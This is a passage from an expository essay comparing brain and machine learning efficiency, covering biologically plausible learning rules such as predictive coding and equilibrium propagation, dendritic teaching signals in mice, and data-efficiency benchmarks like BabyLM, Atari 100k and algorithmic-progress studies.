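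A much cruder solution is to send the same signal everywhere. Dopamine works roughly like this, reaching large groups of neurons after a success whether or not each one contributed. In MIT's news article *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026), the neuroscientist Mark Harnett says such learning works but is inefficient, because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". A network with a million connections would get one number per attempt and would need a great many attempts to find which connections helped.

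Backpropagation is hard to reconcile with real neurons. The error has to travel back through connections as strong as the forward ones, but a synapse passes signals mainly one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections that matched the first. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, note that matching strengths could develop on their own if synapses gradually decay, and that learning can work without a perfect match. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists other difficulties. Backpropagation has a separate learning phase, during which something must store the earlier activity, but a brain keeps responding to the world as it learns. Errors in an artificial network also don't change its activity, whereas feedback in a living brain strongly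 affects how neurons fire.

These objections are to the mechanism, and a brain might still compute much the same corrections in another way. Most of the candidate rules are proposals for how it could do so.

### Does the whole cortex run one algorithm?

Byrnes's argument for a short algorithm relies on the cortex being uniform. Jacob Cannell collects the best-known evidence in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle found the same simple architecture across the cortex. Later, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to feed the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That tissue developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and the ferrets could see with it. Some blind people navigate by clicking and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely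 in what would otherwise be visual cortex.

The rewired ferrets didn't see as well as normal ones. Cannell suggests that the surgery may be to blame, which is reasonable, but auditory cortex might also be slightly less suited to vision from the start. He also concedes that the same areas appear in the same places in every brain. This long looked like strong evidence for specialised, inherited modules, but it may only mean that the nerves from the eyes and ears always arrive at the same places.

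A recent map of mouse cortex provides a more detailed test. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons while one mouse watched videos, then imaged a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex with electron microscopes. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the map to study which neurons connect. They followed the output fibres of 148 neurons to 4,811 partners. They compared these partners with bystanders, neurons whose input branches passed within five thousandths of a millimetre of the same fibre but formed no synapse with it. Neurons responded to the videos more like their partners than like the bystanders. This held within and between visual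 areas, including for feedback connections from higher areas to lower ones. Synapses between similarly tuned neurons were also slightly larger, but the correlation was only 0.03, so similarity accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in size.

We would expect a general learning rule to produce a wiring pattern that repeats across layers and areas. Ding and colleagues say that the pattern fits Hebbian plasticity, the idea that neurons that fire together wire together. But they also trained an ordinary artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, and it developed the same pattern to a similar degree. Removing its connections between similar units damaged performance more than removing equally strong connections at random. The pattern is evidently useful, but if ordinary training produces it too, we can't use it to identify which rule the mouse uses. We also can't use a map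 of one adult mouse to separate wiring that the animal inherited from wiring that it learned.

Cannell also observes that many different learning algorithms develop cortex-like features when they train on natural images or sounds. He counts this in favour of one general algorithm. The same observation makes cortex-like features weak evidence for any particular algorithm, including one that nobody has found.

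The map also shows much specialised circuitry. In *The synaptic architecture of layer 5 thick tufted excitatory neurons*, one class of large output neurons connects locally mostly to certain types of inhibitory cell, which connect back to it. Nobody knows whether an engineer could leave such details out or whether they are what makes the learning fast. A description that needs dozens of cell types is much longer than the phrase "uniform learning algorithm" suggests.

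The cortex also depends on other structures. On Cannell's account, the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei beneath it, act like a central processor that learns to direct information between cortical areas. The hippocampus stores recent experience, and the amygdala and its neighbours estimate how good or bad things are. Although Cannell is one of the strongest advocates of a universal learning algorithm, he counts the learning and reward machinery, the rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits as innate. Much of the disagreement with believers in evolved priors is about how small that library is and how rough the layout is.

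A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks there may be little left to find, quoting Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also says that several designs quite unlike the transformer now perform about as well, which suggests that they all face the same bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. If that is right, the brain's advantage must come from size, priors or extra computation.

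### Predictive coding

Of the candidates, predictive coding has the strongest case for outperforming backpropagation. Each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons carry the difference between prediction and activity. When the correct answer arrives, the network first changes its activity to minimize the total error. It then changes its connections so that it will produce the new pattern by itself next time. Song and colleagues call this order prospective configuration. The change at each synapse depends only on the activity of the neuron on one side and the error of the neuron on the other.

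Song and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing because of an ear injury. It should lower its expectation of hearing the water without changing its expectation of smelling the salmon.

The arithmetic is simple in a network with one input neuron for the sight of the river, one hidden neuron, and one output neuron each for sound and smell. If every connection starts at strength 1, the network predicts both. To correct the sound prediction, backpropagation weakens the two connections on the path to the sound output. The first of these is also on the path to the smell output, so for small adjustments the predicted smell falls half as much as the predicted sound, even though the smell prediction was correct.

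Predictive coding fixes the sound at 0 and the smell at 1, then lets the hidden neuron's activity h settle where the total error is smallest:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h-1)^2 + (0-h)^2 + (1-h)^2\right]$$

The minimum is at h = 2/3. The hidden neuron now predicts too weak a smell, so its connection to the smell output grows stronger and makes up for most of the loss. The expected smell falls only a seventh as much as the expected sound.

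Song and colleagues found similar advantages in larger simulations. In a 15-layer network that classified pictures, errors fell faster under predictive coding than under backpropagation, and the difference grew with depth. Predictive coding also did better with few training examples, and it forgot less when the network alternated between two sets of clothing pictures. It relied much less than backpropagation on averaging corrections over a batch of examples, which developers normally do. Animals usually have to learn from one event at a time, so this advantage may matter more in nature than in a data centre.

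They also used predictive coding to reproduce some odd results from experiments on people. In one, volunteers chose between two options, one of which paid out more often, and which option was better sometimes changed. After a loss on one option, brain scans suggested that people expected more from the other, although they had learned nothing about it directly. A small network trained with predictive coding did the same, but one trained with backpropagation did not. However, the team had given both networks a single hidden neuron to represent which option was better. This is already a useful prior about the task, so the result reflects the prior as well as the learning rule.

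*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) works out when the advantage should appear. It measures target alignment, which compares the direction the output moves after an update with the direction of the correct answer. A perfect score is 1, and in the bear's tiny network backpropagation scores 0.89 and predictive coding 0.99. The paper derives formulas for simplified networks whose units only add and multiply, and finds that predictive coding gains most in networks that are deep, narrow or already trained. The gain in already trained networks is interesting because current models are particularly bad at learning one more skill after pretraining. The evidence so far comes from small experiments.

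Predictive coding has been hard to scale to larger networks. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), the standard method matched or nearly matched backpropagation in shallow networks but did badly in deeper ones until the team changed both how activity settles and how connections update. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) extended the method to more than 100 layers, but on simple tasks. Nobody seems to have shown that predictive coding can train a large language model, let alone on a thousandth of the usual text.

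### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation also lets a network settle, but compares two settled states. In the first, the network responds freely to its input. In the second, a weak force nudges its output towards the correct answer, and the disturbance spreads back through the layers. Each connection then changes according to how its local conditions differ between the two states:

$$\nabla_\theta C \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}(\text{nudged}) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}(\text{free})\right]$$

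C is the error at the output, θ stands for the connection strengths, F is the energy the network minimises as it settles, and β is the strength of the nudge. A synapse needs no signal from distant layers, but it must retain some trace of the first state while the network settles into the second.

As β shrinks towards zero, the right side becomes exactly the correction that backpropagation computes. Equilibrium propagation could therefore explain how living tissue, or an energy-saving chip, matches backpropagation. In this limit, it can't explain why a brain would learn from less data than backpropagation does.

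Experiments support this. In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, E P and Srinivasan (2025) reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, about the same as a similar network trained with backpropagation. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) used equilibrium propagation to train a predictive-coding network on the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the first time either method had been applied to it. They repeated each test with backpropagation. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network's first guess got wrong. The cost function is the formula that scores each answer during training.

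| Images | Cost function | Equilibrium propagation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Squared error | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared error | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 34.7 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | Squared error | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | Cross-entropy | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet, full size | Cross-entropy | 33.8 | 32.4 |

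On the smaller images, switching between the two learning rules changed the error by half a point at most. Switching between cost functions changed it by 2 to 11 points, though part of the largest difference came from a poor choice of starting weights. So at least in these networks, the cost function matters far more than the rule for assigning credit. The search for a new learning rule may be slightly misplaced if a better cost function would improve learning more.

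Kerjan and colleagues' results also pose a problem for Song and colleagues' explanation that predictive coding owes its advantage to large changes in activity before the connections change. On the shrunken ImageNet pictures, the best versions that nudge the output gently, which keeps the method close to backpropagation, clearly beat the version that sets the output directly. But the two teams tested different things. Kerjan's team showed the network every image many times and compared final accuracy. A rule could do no better on final accuracy and still learn more from the first showing of an image.

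### Teaching signals in dendrites

Other candidate rules are based on the shape of the neuron. Pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells, receive input through branches called dendrites. Input from the senses and lower areas tends to arrive near the cell body, while feedback from higher areas arrives at a tuft of dendrites near the surface of the brain. These separate zones could let a neuron process ordinary input and receive corrections at the same time without mixing them up.

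In dendritic-error models, activity in the upper branches represents how much the neuron should change, and the synapses near the cell body adjust accordingly. Most such models approximate backpropagation or target propagation, a related method that sends back desired activities instead of errors. The models have to keep feedback from distorting the neuron's ordinary output. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists several ways to do this, such as keeping the feedback weak, filtering it at a different speed, or having other cells predict and cancel it. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* represents the errors in separate neurons and lets learning run continuously, so earlier activity doesn't have to be stored.

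Burst-dependent models use the timing of a neuron's output spikes. Feedback to the upper dendrites makes the neuron more likely to fire a rapid burst of spikes instead of a single one. A recently active synapse grows stronger if a burst follows and weaker if a single spike does, so an unusually high rate of bursts strengthens it overall. In simulations that Payeur and colleagues published in 2021, this rule trained networks with several layers and also approximated backpropagation.

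Unlike the other rules, behavioural-timescale plasticity can work in a single trial. Bittner and colleagues described it in the mouse hippocampus in 2017. When a neuron there has a long electrical surge in its dendrites, it strengthens synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after. A neuron can therefore start responding to one particular place on a track after the mouse has run past it once. The synapse needs the surge and a trace of its own recent activity. This allows very fast memory, but the rule doesn't determine which neuron should have the surge, which is most of the credit assignment problem. Fast learning in a single cell and useful learning across many layers may well be separate abilities. *Transient boosting of action potential backpropagation for few-shot temporal pattern learning* models rapid learning in cortical neurons and has a similar limitation, since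 it can't address how they combine sensory input with feedback from higher areas.

### What neurons do while a mouse learns

Until recently, researchers could test these rules mainly in brain slices or on a computer. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* describes an experiment by Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), who watched individual synapses in mice while the animals learned. They found that a single neuron followed more than one rule. In motor cortex neurons, synapses on the upper dendrites grew stronger if they were active together with their neighbours, while synapses on the lower dendrites grew stronger if they were active when the neuron itself fired. When the team stopped neurons from firing, only the lower synapses lost much of their ability to strengthen.

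This counts somewhat against a single uniform rule, but two rules are still few. We might expect a neuron that receives sensory input on one set of branches and feedback on another to treat them differently, and most of the dendritic models assume that it does. Evidence that each region of the cortex had its own set of rules would count much more strongly against the compact-algorithm account.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked for the corrections themselves. Nobody knows how one neuron out of millions affects an ordinary skill, or therefore which correction it should receive, so they invented a skill. In each of six mice, they picked two groups of four or five neurons in the retrosplenial cortex and connected them by computer to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group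 turned the stripes towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned them away. The mouse got a drop of sugary liquid when the stripes reached the target. The mice learned within about a week, mainly by reducing the second group's activity.

The team used a fluorescent marker of activity to measure whether each neuron's upper dendrite was more or less active than expected from its cell body's activity. When the stripes moved towards the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively active and those of the unhelpful neurons relatively quiet. When the stripes moved away, the pattern reversed. The two groups showed opposite signals in all six mice, whereas a single signal broadcast to every cell would have affected both groups in the same way.

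Francioni and colleagues then used light to switch on inhibitory cells that quieten the upper dendrites in the cortex's top layer. The opposing signals disappeared, and the mice no longer learned properly. This suggests that the dendrites matter for learning, though the treatment also made the neurons active less often, which could itself have impaired learning.

The signals are small: from the dendrites, a computer could predict before the outcome whether a trial would succeed with 57% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Unlike the error signals in standard backpropagation, they reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking, not its size. Francioni and colleagues don't yet know where the signals come from, or whether they change synapses or only help to control activity from moment to moment. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues,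 2026) has since reported different information in the upper dendrites and cell bodies of frontal cortex neurons in mice learning a movement task, so the separation isn't limited to one region.

This is probably the best evidence so far that the cortex gives individual neurons their own corrections. It makes the brain look more like an artificial network, which is a problem for the idea that brains need less data because they assign credit differently. If mice use something like backpropagation, their data efficiency must have another explanation.

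### What a discovery would show

Neuroscientists could establish beyond doubt which learning rule the cortex uses and still not know why brains need less data than machines. If engineers ran the rule on a computer and it needed as much data as backpropagation, the discovery would solve an old problem in neuroscience but would not rule out any explanation of the brain's data efficiency.

The compact-algorithm account requires the rule to do much better from the same data. A fair test would meet the conditions for a small laboratory's result and also give both methods networks of the same size, the same examples in the same order and equally careful tuning. It would also count the computation each method uses, since predictive coding updates the network's activity repeatedly for every example until it settles.

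A twofold gain would explain almost none of the gap in text, and no published simulation shows a gain close to a thousandfold. This is only weak evidence against a better rule, because the largest experiments measured final accuracy on plentiful data, and the experiments on scarce data used small networks.

A rule might also learn quickly only with the help of other evolved structure. If it learned quickly when engineers copied the cortex's cell types and connections, but slowly in a randomly wired network, the wiring would explain most of the speed. Similarly, if a rule needed a long list of innate drives to direct it towards useful experiences, those drives would explain most of its success. Finding several unrelated rules in different regions would also favour costly evolved priors, since each rule would have had to evolve and work with the others.

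The MICrONS map makes a crude version of the wiring test possible. A team could build one network with the measured pattern of connections between cell types and another with the same number of connections placed at random, then train both with the same rule. But an adult mouse's wiring includes what the mouse has learned. A map of a newborn mouse's cortex would be much better, because any advantage it gave would have to come from genes and development before birth.

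Even if neuroscientists clearly identified a simple learning rule in the cortex, that wouldn't show the rule was easy to find, since they have already spent decades and billions of dollars looking for it.

### Would the existing papers supply the rest?

Byrnes thinks the hard part is understanding in broad outline how the brain figures things out. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that once people understand this, they will have a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers to draw on. If their first brain-like system gets stuck, they can look up whichever of the brain's tricks it lacks. He therefore expects that getting from a brain-like system that does anything impressive to superintelligence will take very little research.

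Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts this in a comment on the post. He says a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but developing them to their current state still took many years of research. He also thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model. He expects early brain-like systems to need something like 1,000 times as much computation as a person's brain uses in a lifetime, and thinks closing that gap will take a while. He accepts that the neuroscience literature could make everything work all at once, but considers it unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research.

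Another commenter asks why there should be only one main idea. Evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm was presumably useful when it appeared. There might be 20 such innovations, each hard to work out and each making an AI somewhat smarter. A third commenter answers that people needn't find the parts in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from simpler engines that all worked, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

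Byrnes replies that partial versions will exist but won't impress anyone, because language models can already do everything these versions will do. He adds that AI researchers already know about most of the brain's other methods, such as learning from errors in predicted reward, but lack the cortex's. This weakens his point about the papers, because researchers would then need the literature mainly for details of the cortex, and its theories about those details contradict one another.

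Predictive coding offers a small test of the claim. By 2017, researchers had its standard learning procedure and a large literature on the cortex, but they didn't train such a network on the full ImageNet collection until 2026. The improvements that made this possible came mostly from engineering. The most accurate version compared one state nudged towards the right answer with another nudged away from it. Kerjan and colleagues suspect that nobody had tried this with predictive coding because it is hard to justify as neuroscience. In this case, attention to the brain may have slowed the engineers down. Byrnes could fairly answer that predictive coding is the wrong theory, and that no number of papers would make a wrong theory work.

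Francioni's experiment is a better case for him. The idea that corrections arrive at the upper dendrites came from years of work on where feedback fibres end and how dendrites respond, and because of it the team knew exactly where to point the microscope. With a correct theory of the cortex, much of the literature might become useful in the same way. But papers on living tissue rarely contain the settings that make an algorithm run well on a chip, such as how large each adjustment should be or how long activity should settle. Engineers would have to find those by trial and error, and Greenblatt is probably right that a correct theory alone would not make this part quick.

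## Steady or sudden gains on data-efficiency benchmarks

Many research groups compete to train models that learn as much as possible from a small, fixed amount of data, and their records show how fast machines are catching up with people. If human data efficiency comes from many separate ingredients, researchers should find them one at a time, and each should improve the record a little. The record should instead barely improve for years and then jump if human data efficiency comes from one missing idea.

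This inference can fail because a costly prior could produce a sudden gain if a company released it all at once, and a simple algorithm could produce steady gains if researchers found it in pieces. The transformer can be described on a page, but it combines attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, which different researchers published between 2014 and 2016. Each of these improved older networks. A sudden gain might be two or three times as likely under the simple-algorithm account as under the costly-prior account, but it is very unlikely to be twenty times as likely.

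### A child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge has run every year since 2023. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age 13, or on 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers train baseline models for comparison. The tests change from year to year, so scores are comparable only within the same year.

| Year | Words | Winner | Winner's score | Best baseline |
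|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | ELC-BERT | 74 | 60 |
| 2023 | 10 million | ELC-BERT | 66 | 50 |
| 2024 | 100 million | GPT-BERT | 75.7 | 64.8 |
| 2024 | 10 million | GPT-BERT | 70.4 | 61.6 |
| 2025, language tasks | 100 million | Simple-Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 2025, language tasks | 10 million | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) covers the first round, in which 31 teams entered 162 models. ELC-BERT scored 74 overall, ahead of the 71 scored by Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. But ELC-BERT's lead came from one test worth a fifth of the total. In that test, a model learns to sort sentences from examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, such as whether the word "the" appears, and it scores well if it learns the grammatical rule. ELC-BERT scored 47 on it and Llama 2 scored 26. Without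 that test, Llama 2 would have led by a point or two.

BLiMP, the main grammar test, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them acceptable, and the model has to give that one the higher probability. ELC-BERT was right 85% of the time and Llama 2 84%, while the best entry was about 3% short of people. So a fairly ordinary transformer trained on many passes through 100 million words judges English grammar about as well as a model trained on over 10,000 times as much text. By this measure, the gap had almost closed by 2023 without any great discovery.

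GPT-BERT won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge by combining two training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in hidden words. It raised the BLiMP grammar score to 86.1%, 2.5 points below people. But Michael Hu, Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that most entries did little better than chance on a new test of everyday physical and social knowledge. The best scored 58.4%, where guessing gives 50%. They suggest that the training text may not contain this knowledge. Children can learn such things, like what happens when a cup falls off a table, from sources other than text.

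The organisers also estimated how much each method changed an entry's score, allowing for the other methods it used. New training objectives added 4.5 points on average, new datasets 4.8 and new architectures 3.5. Building linguistic assumptions into the model lowered the score by 7.3 points. Ordering the training text from easy to hard, the most popular method, seemed to lower it too. The result for linguistic assumptions doesn't favour either explanation, because hand-written grammar should be useless if brains learn with a simple algorithm, and a poor substitute for evolved priors if they rely on those.

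Scores also rose with computation. One strong entry went through its text 72 times. For 2025 the organisers therefore allowed only ten passes over 100 million words, and they retrained GPT-BERT under that limit as a baseline. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat this baseline on the language tasks, and that the link between computation and score largely disappeared in the text-only tracks. Models still did worse than people on the reading tasks. A separate study at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary conventions of conversation.

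The lack of progress in 2025 is ambiguous because fewer people were trying. The number of entries fell from 162 to 64 to 32 over the three years.

Charpentier and colleagues had also hoped to test the models with instructions in the prompt, but models trained on so little data couldn't learn from a prompt. Earlier research had found that the components needed for this kind of learning, which find and copy earlier patterns, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Lee's team got many more of these components by first training on just 164 million tokens from cellular automata. The threshold may therefore depend on the kind of data as much as the amount.

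The organisers merged two tracks into the main ones for 2026. As they explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no model that learned from a teacher's feedback had beaten the text-only entries, and no model trained on pictures and text had beaten the baselines. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules still don't limit computation within the ten passes, so a team can run the same layers repeatedly on each word.

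A sister competition in Chinese attracted 18 teams, and each of its three tracks had a different winner. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes three different approaches among the top entries: pretraining that takes account of the writing system, internal representations that match brain data, and a compact model with an ordered curriculum. The evolved-priors account predicts small gains from unrelated tricks, but we would also expect them if everyone were still missing the main idea.

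### Fixed data, unlimited computation

BabyLM's organisers try to keep computation down. Other researchers fix the data and use as much computation as they like, which tests more directly how far computation can make up for limited data. Kim's team used a stronger penalty on large parameters, which let bigger networks learn from 200 million tokens. They then used ensembles, in which several networks train separately on the same data and their predictions are averaged. The averaged predictions are better than those of any single network, probably because each network learns slightly different patterns.

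Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter networks performed as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much data. If each network made 16 passes over the data, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, training took about 80 times as much computation as one network making one pass. The factor for data was 2.09 for the best single network, and the team extrapolates to 5.17 for infinitely many infinitely large networks.

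The saving shows no sign of growing with scale. The team fitted error curves to runs on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and the exponents for the old and new recipes were nearly equal, between 0.23 and 0.24. A constant fivefold saving would cut a 30-trillion-token corpus to 6 trillion tokens, still 30,000 times what a person takes in. The similar exponents fit the view that these methods get more from the same kind of learning.

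When the team trained one small network of 300 million parameters on the original data mixed with text written by an ensemble of eight networks, it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. More surprisingly, a network trained on the real text and the output of a second network of the same size did much better than that second network. No larger model was involved, so the improvement must have come from extra computation on the same data.

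The largest reported reduction in data was in teaching mathematics to an already trained model. An ensemble of eight copies of a Llama model, each given 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single copy given all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, so Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold reduction. Part of this came from better settings, since smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, and nobody tuned the 73-billion-token run in the same way. The result is still one of the few direct measurements of marginal data efficiency, and it suggests that developers could teach a trained model with much less data if data were scarce enough.

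Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest on the same problem. Every entrant gets 100 million tokens of web text, and the model with the lowest error on unseen text wins. The table shows selected records from the track with almost no limit on computation. GPU time is calculated from the published run times.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Error | GPU time compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
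| 26 February | One network of 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 | 1 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such networks | 3.264 | 9 |
| 5 March | Better architecture, longer training | 3.166 | 14 |
| 7 March | Each network also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 20 |
| 13 March | Ten networks, with some layers run repeatedly | 3.089 | 49 |
| 19 March | Larger networks, more repetition of layers | 3.045 | 112 |
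| 31 March | Twenty networks | 3.024 | 235 |
| 23 April | More networks and several smaller changes | 3.001 | 347 |

This is equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 30 to 20. By mid-March, Q Labs reported that ten networks with 18 billion parameters in total had learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion, a tenfold data saving. Going from a single network to this result took a few weeks, but much of the apparently sudden gain came from contestants using more GPU time.

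A second track allows only one hour on eight chips, which isolates the effect of better methods. Its error fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, through 19 successive improvements. The largest was 0.027, about an eighth of the total. The unlimited track had first reached roughly 3.195 in early March with runs of seven hours, so small refinements had cut the computation needed to about a seventh. This is a clear example of steady progress, though two months is a short time for a new idea to emerge.

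Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is another way to get more from a fixed corpus. They pair similar documents, train a model to write the second from the first, and use it to generate many new documents. The final model trains on both real and new text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on up to a trillion tokens did better than one that used the same amount of computation to repeat the real documents. The improvement was around half of what 20 times as much real text would have given. The method uses connections between documents that ordinary pretraining ignores, and it needs no outside model. Supporters of either account could cite it, since it is a short general procedure but also builds in an assumption about how documents relate.

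### Two hours of Atari

Video games are the clearest case of a machine matching people given equal practice. In the Atari 100k benchmark, introduced in 2019, a program gets 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Researchers scale its score so that 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of a human tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

| Program | Year | Mean score | Median score |
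|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% |
| SPR | 2020 | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 112% | 49% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% |

The record nearly tripled in a year when EfficientZero appeared in 2021. EfficientZero made three changes to MuZero, an existing program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. MuZero itself scored less than a third as much with the same two hours of play. The most important change was to train the program's prediction of the next screen to agree with what it then saw. None of the three was a new theory of learning. The rise looks like the jump that a missing idea should produce, but it came from changes that let a known method work on little data.

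BBF got a similar mean score without planning ahead. It used a much larger network, trained more on each move, and periodically reset parts of the network to limit the influence of its earliest experiences. As in Kim's experiments, larger networks helped only once the team had stopped them from overfitting. This supports the idea that size and extra computation partly explain the brain's efficiency.

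Much of EfficientZero's saving in data also came from extra computation. The program considered 50 imagined continuations before each move, and training on one game took several hours on four graphics chips, whereas a person's training ended after two hours of play.

The averages hide large differences between games. A program can score several times the human level at a game that rewards fast reactions, and a few such games raise the mean. People remain far ahead in Private Eye, Seaquest, Alien, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man. In Private Eye, where a detective must collect items across a city and return them, EfficientZero scored about 100 points and the human tester almost 70,000. Such games reward a player who can guess what the objects are for. The tester brought decades of experience to the two hours of play, while the programs started from nothing, so the programs' equal scores on most games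 are more impressive than they may seem.

### The 22,000-fold gain

None of these benchmarks has a long history. The longest record of how learning algorithms improve is for compute efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly gain for language models, which compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At first sight, this suggests a steady stream of discoveries.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find those discoveries. They ran ablations, removing a component from a system and measuring how much worse it got. Most of the famous improvements of the period each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but a small network with all of the improvements needed only 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM, the type of network that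 most language modellers used before the transformer. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total saving to a factor of about 76.

The rest seems to come from changes that save more compute as budgets grow. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformer's lead rose from about 8-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating these curves to 2023 budgets gave the breakdown below, with shares on a logarithmic scale.

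| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of computation between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. The extrapolation is also very long. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would greatly change the 352 figure.

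If the breakdown is roughly right, a single idea can look like steady progress for years. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of transformers grows by about 63% a year, while the budgets of leading models grow 4.1-fold. The gain therefore rises with computation C roughly as

$$\text{gain} \propto C^{0.35}, \qquad\text{since}\qquad 4.1^{0.35} \approx 1.63$$

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the benefit of the old idea by about 2.2, even if nobody discovers anything new. Measured against an earlier transformer, the same series of models shows no progress. Smooth gains are therefore poor evidence that data efficiency depends on many separate ingredients, unless computation was held constant.

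### Did a few ideas do most of the work?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes credits the transformer with a huge improvement, but estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably brought less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes gains from better data, software tuned to particular chips, and methods for handling long texts, which he counts separately.

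Byrnes is interested in an older debate about takeoff. One view, which he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that machine learning researchers soon get close to the best efficiency possible with their hardware and data. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, tools and data of 2017, could plausibly have nearly matched the state of the art in three years. The opposing view is that any new method can be improved by a vast collection of refinements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes holds the first view, except for new paradigms, which he thinks can be hard to find. If engineers got most of the transformer's efficiency within a year or two, they might do the same with a brain-like algorithm, and the transition to superintelligence would then be short.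 He doesn't regard the history of language models as strong evidence for this.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argues, in a reply that Claude largely drafted, that the gains came from many ingredients. The commenter lists 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team didn't test, and estimates that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gives about a twofold gain by itself. The commenter also notes that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two openly published model families from 2023 on a test of common sense using about a tenth of the computation, and that no single technique obviously explained the difference. Byrnes answers that Gopher may just have had better data, since its corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books. A member of Gundlach's team adds that most of the listed techniques came after the period the team studied.

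Others doubt the small experiments because, if the transformer's advantage is hard to see in tiny networks, the ablations might miss other improvements too. Gundlach and colleagues checked this for a group of four later refinements and found almost no change with scale, but they only tested up to 29 million parameters. According to Byrnes, Ho has since accepted their main point about his estimate but raised the same worry about scale.

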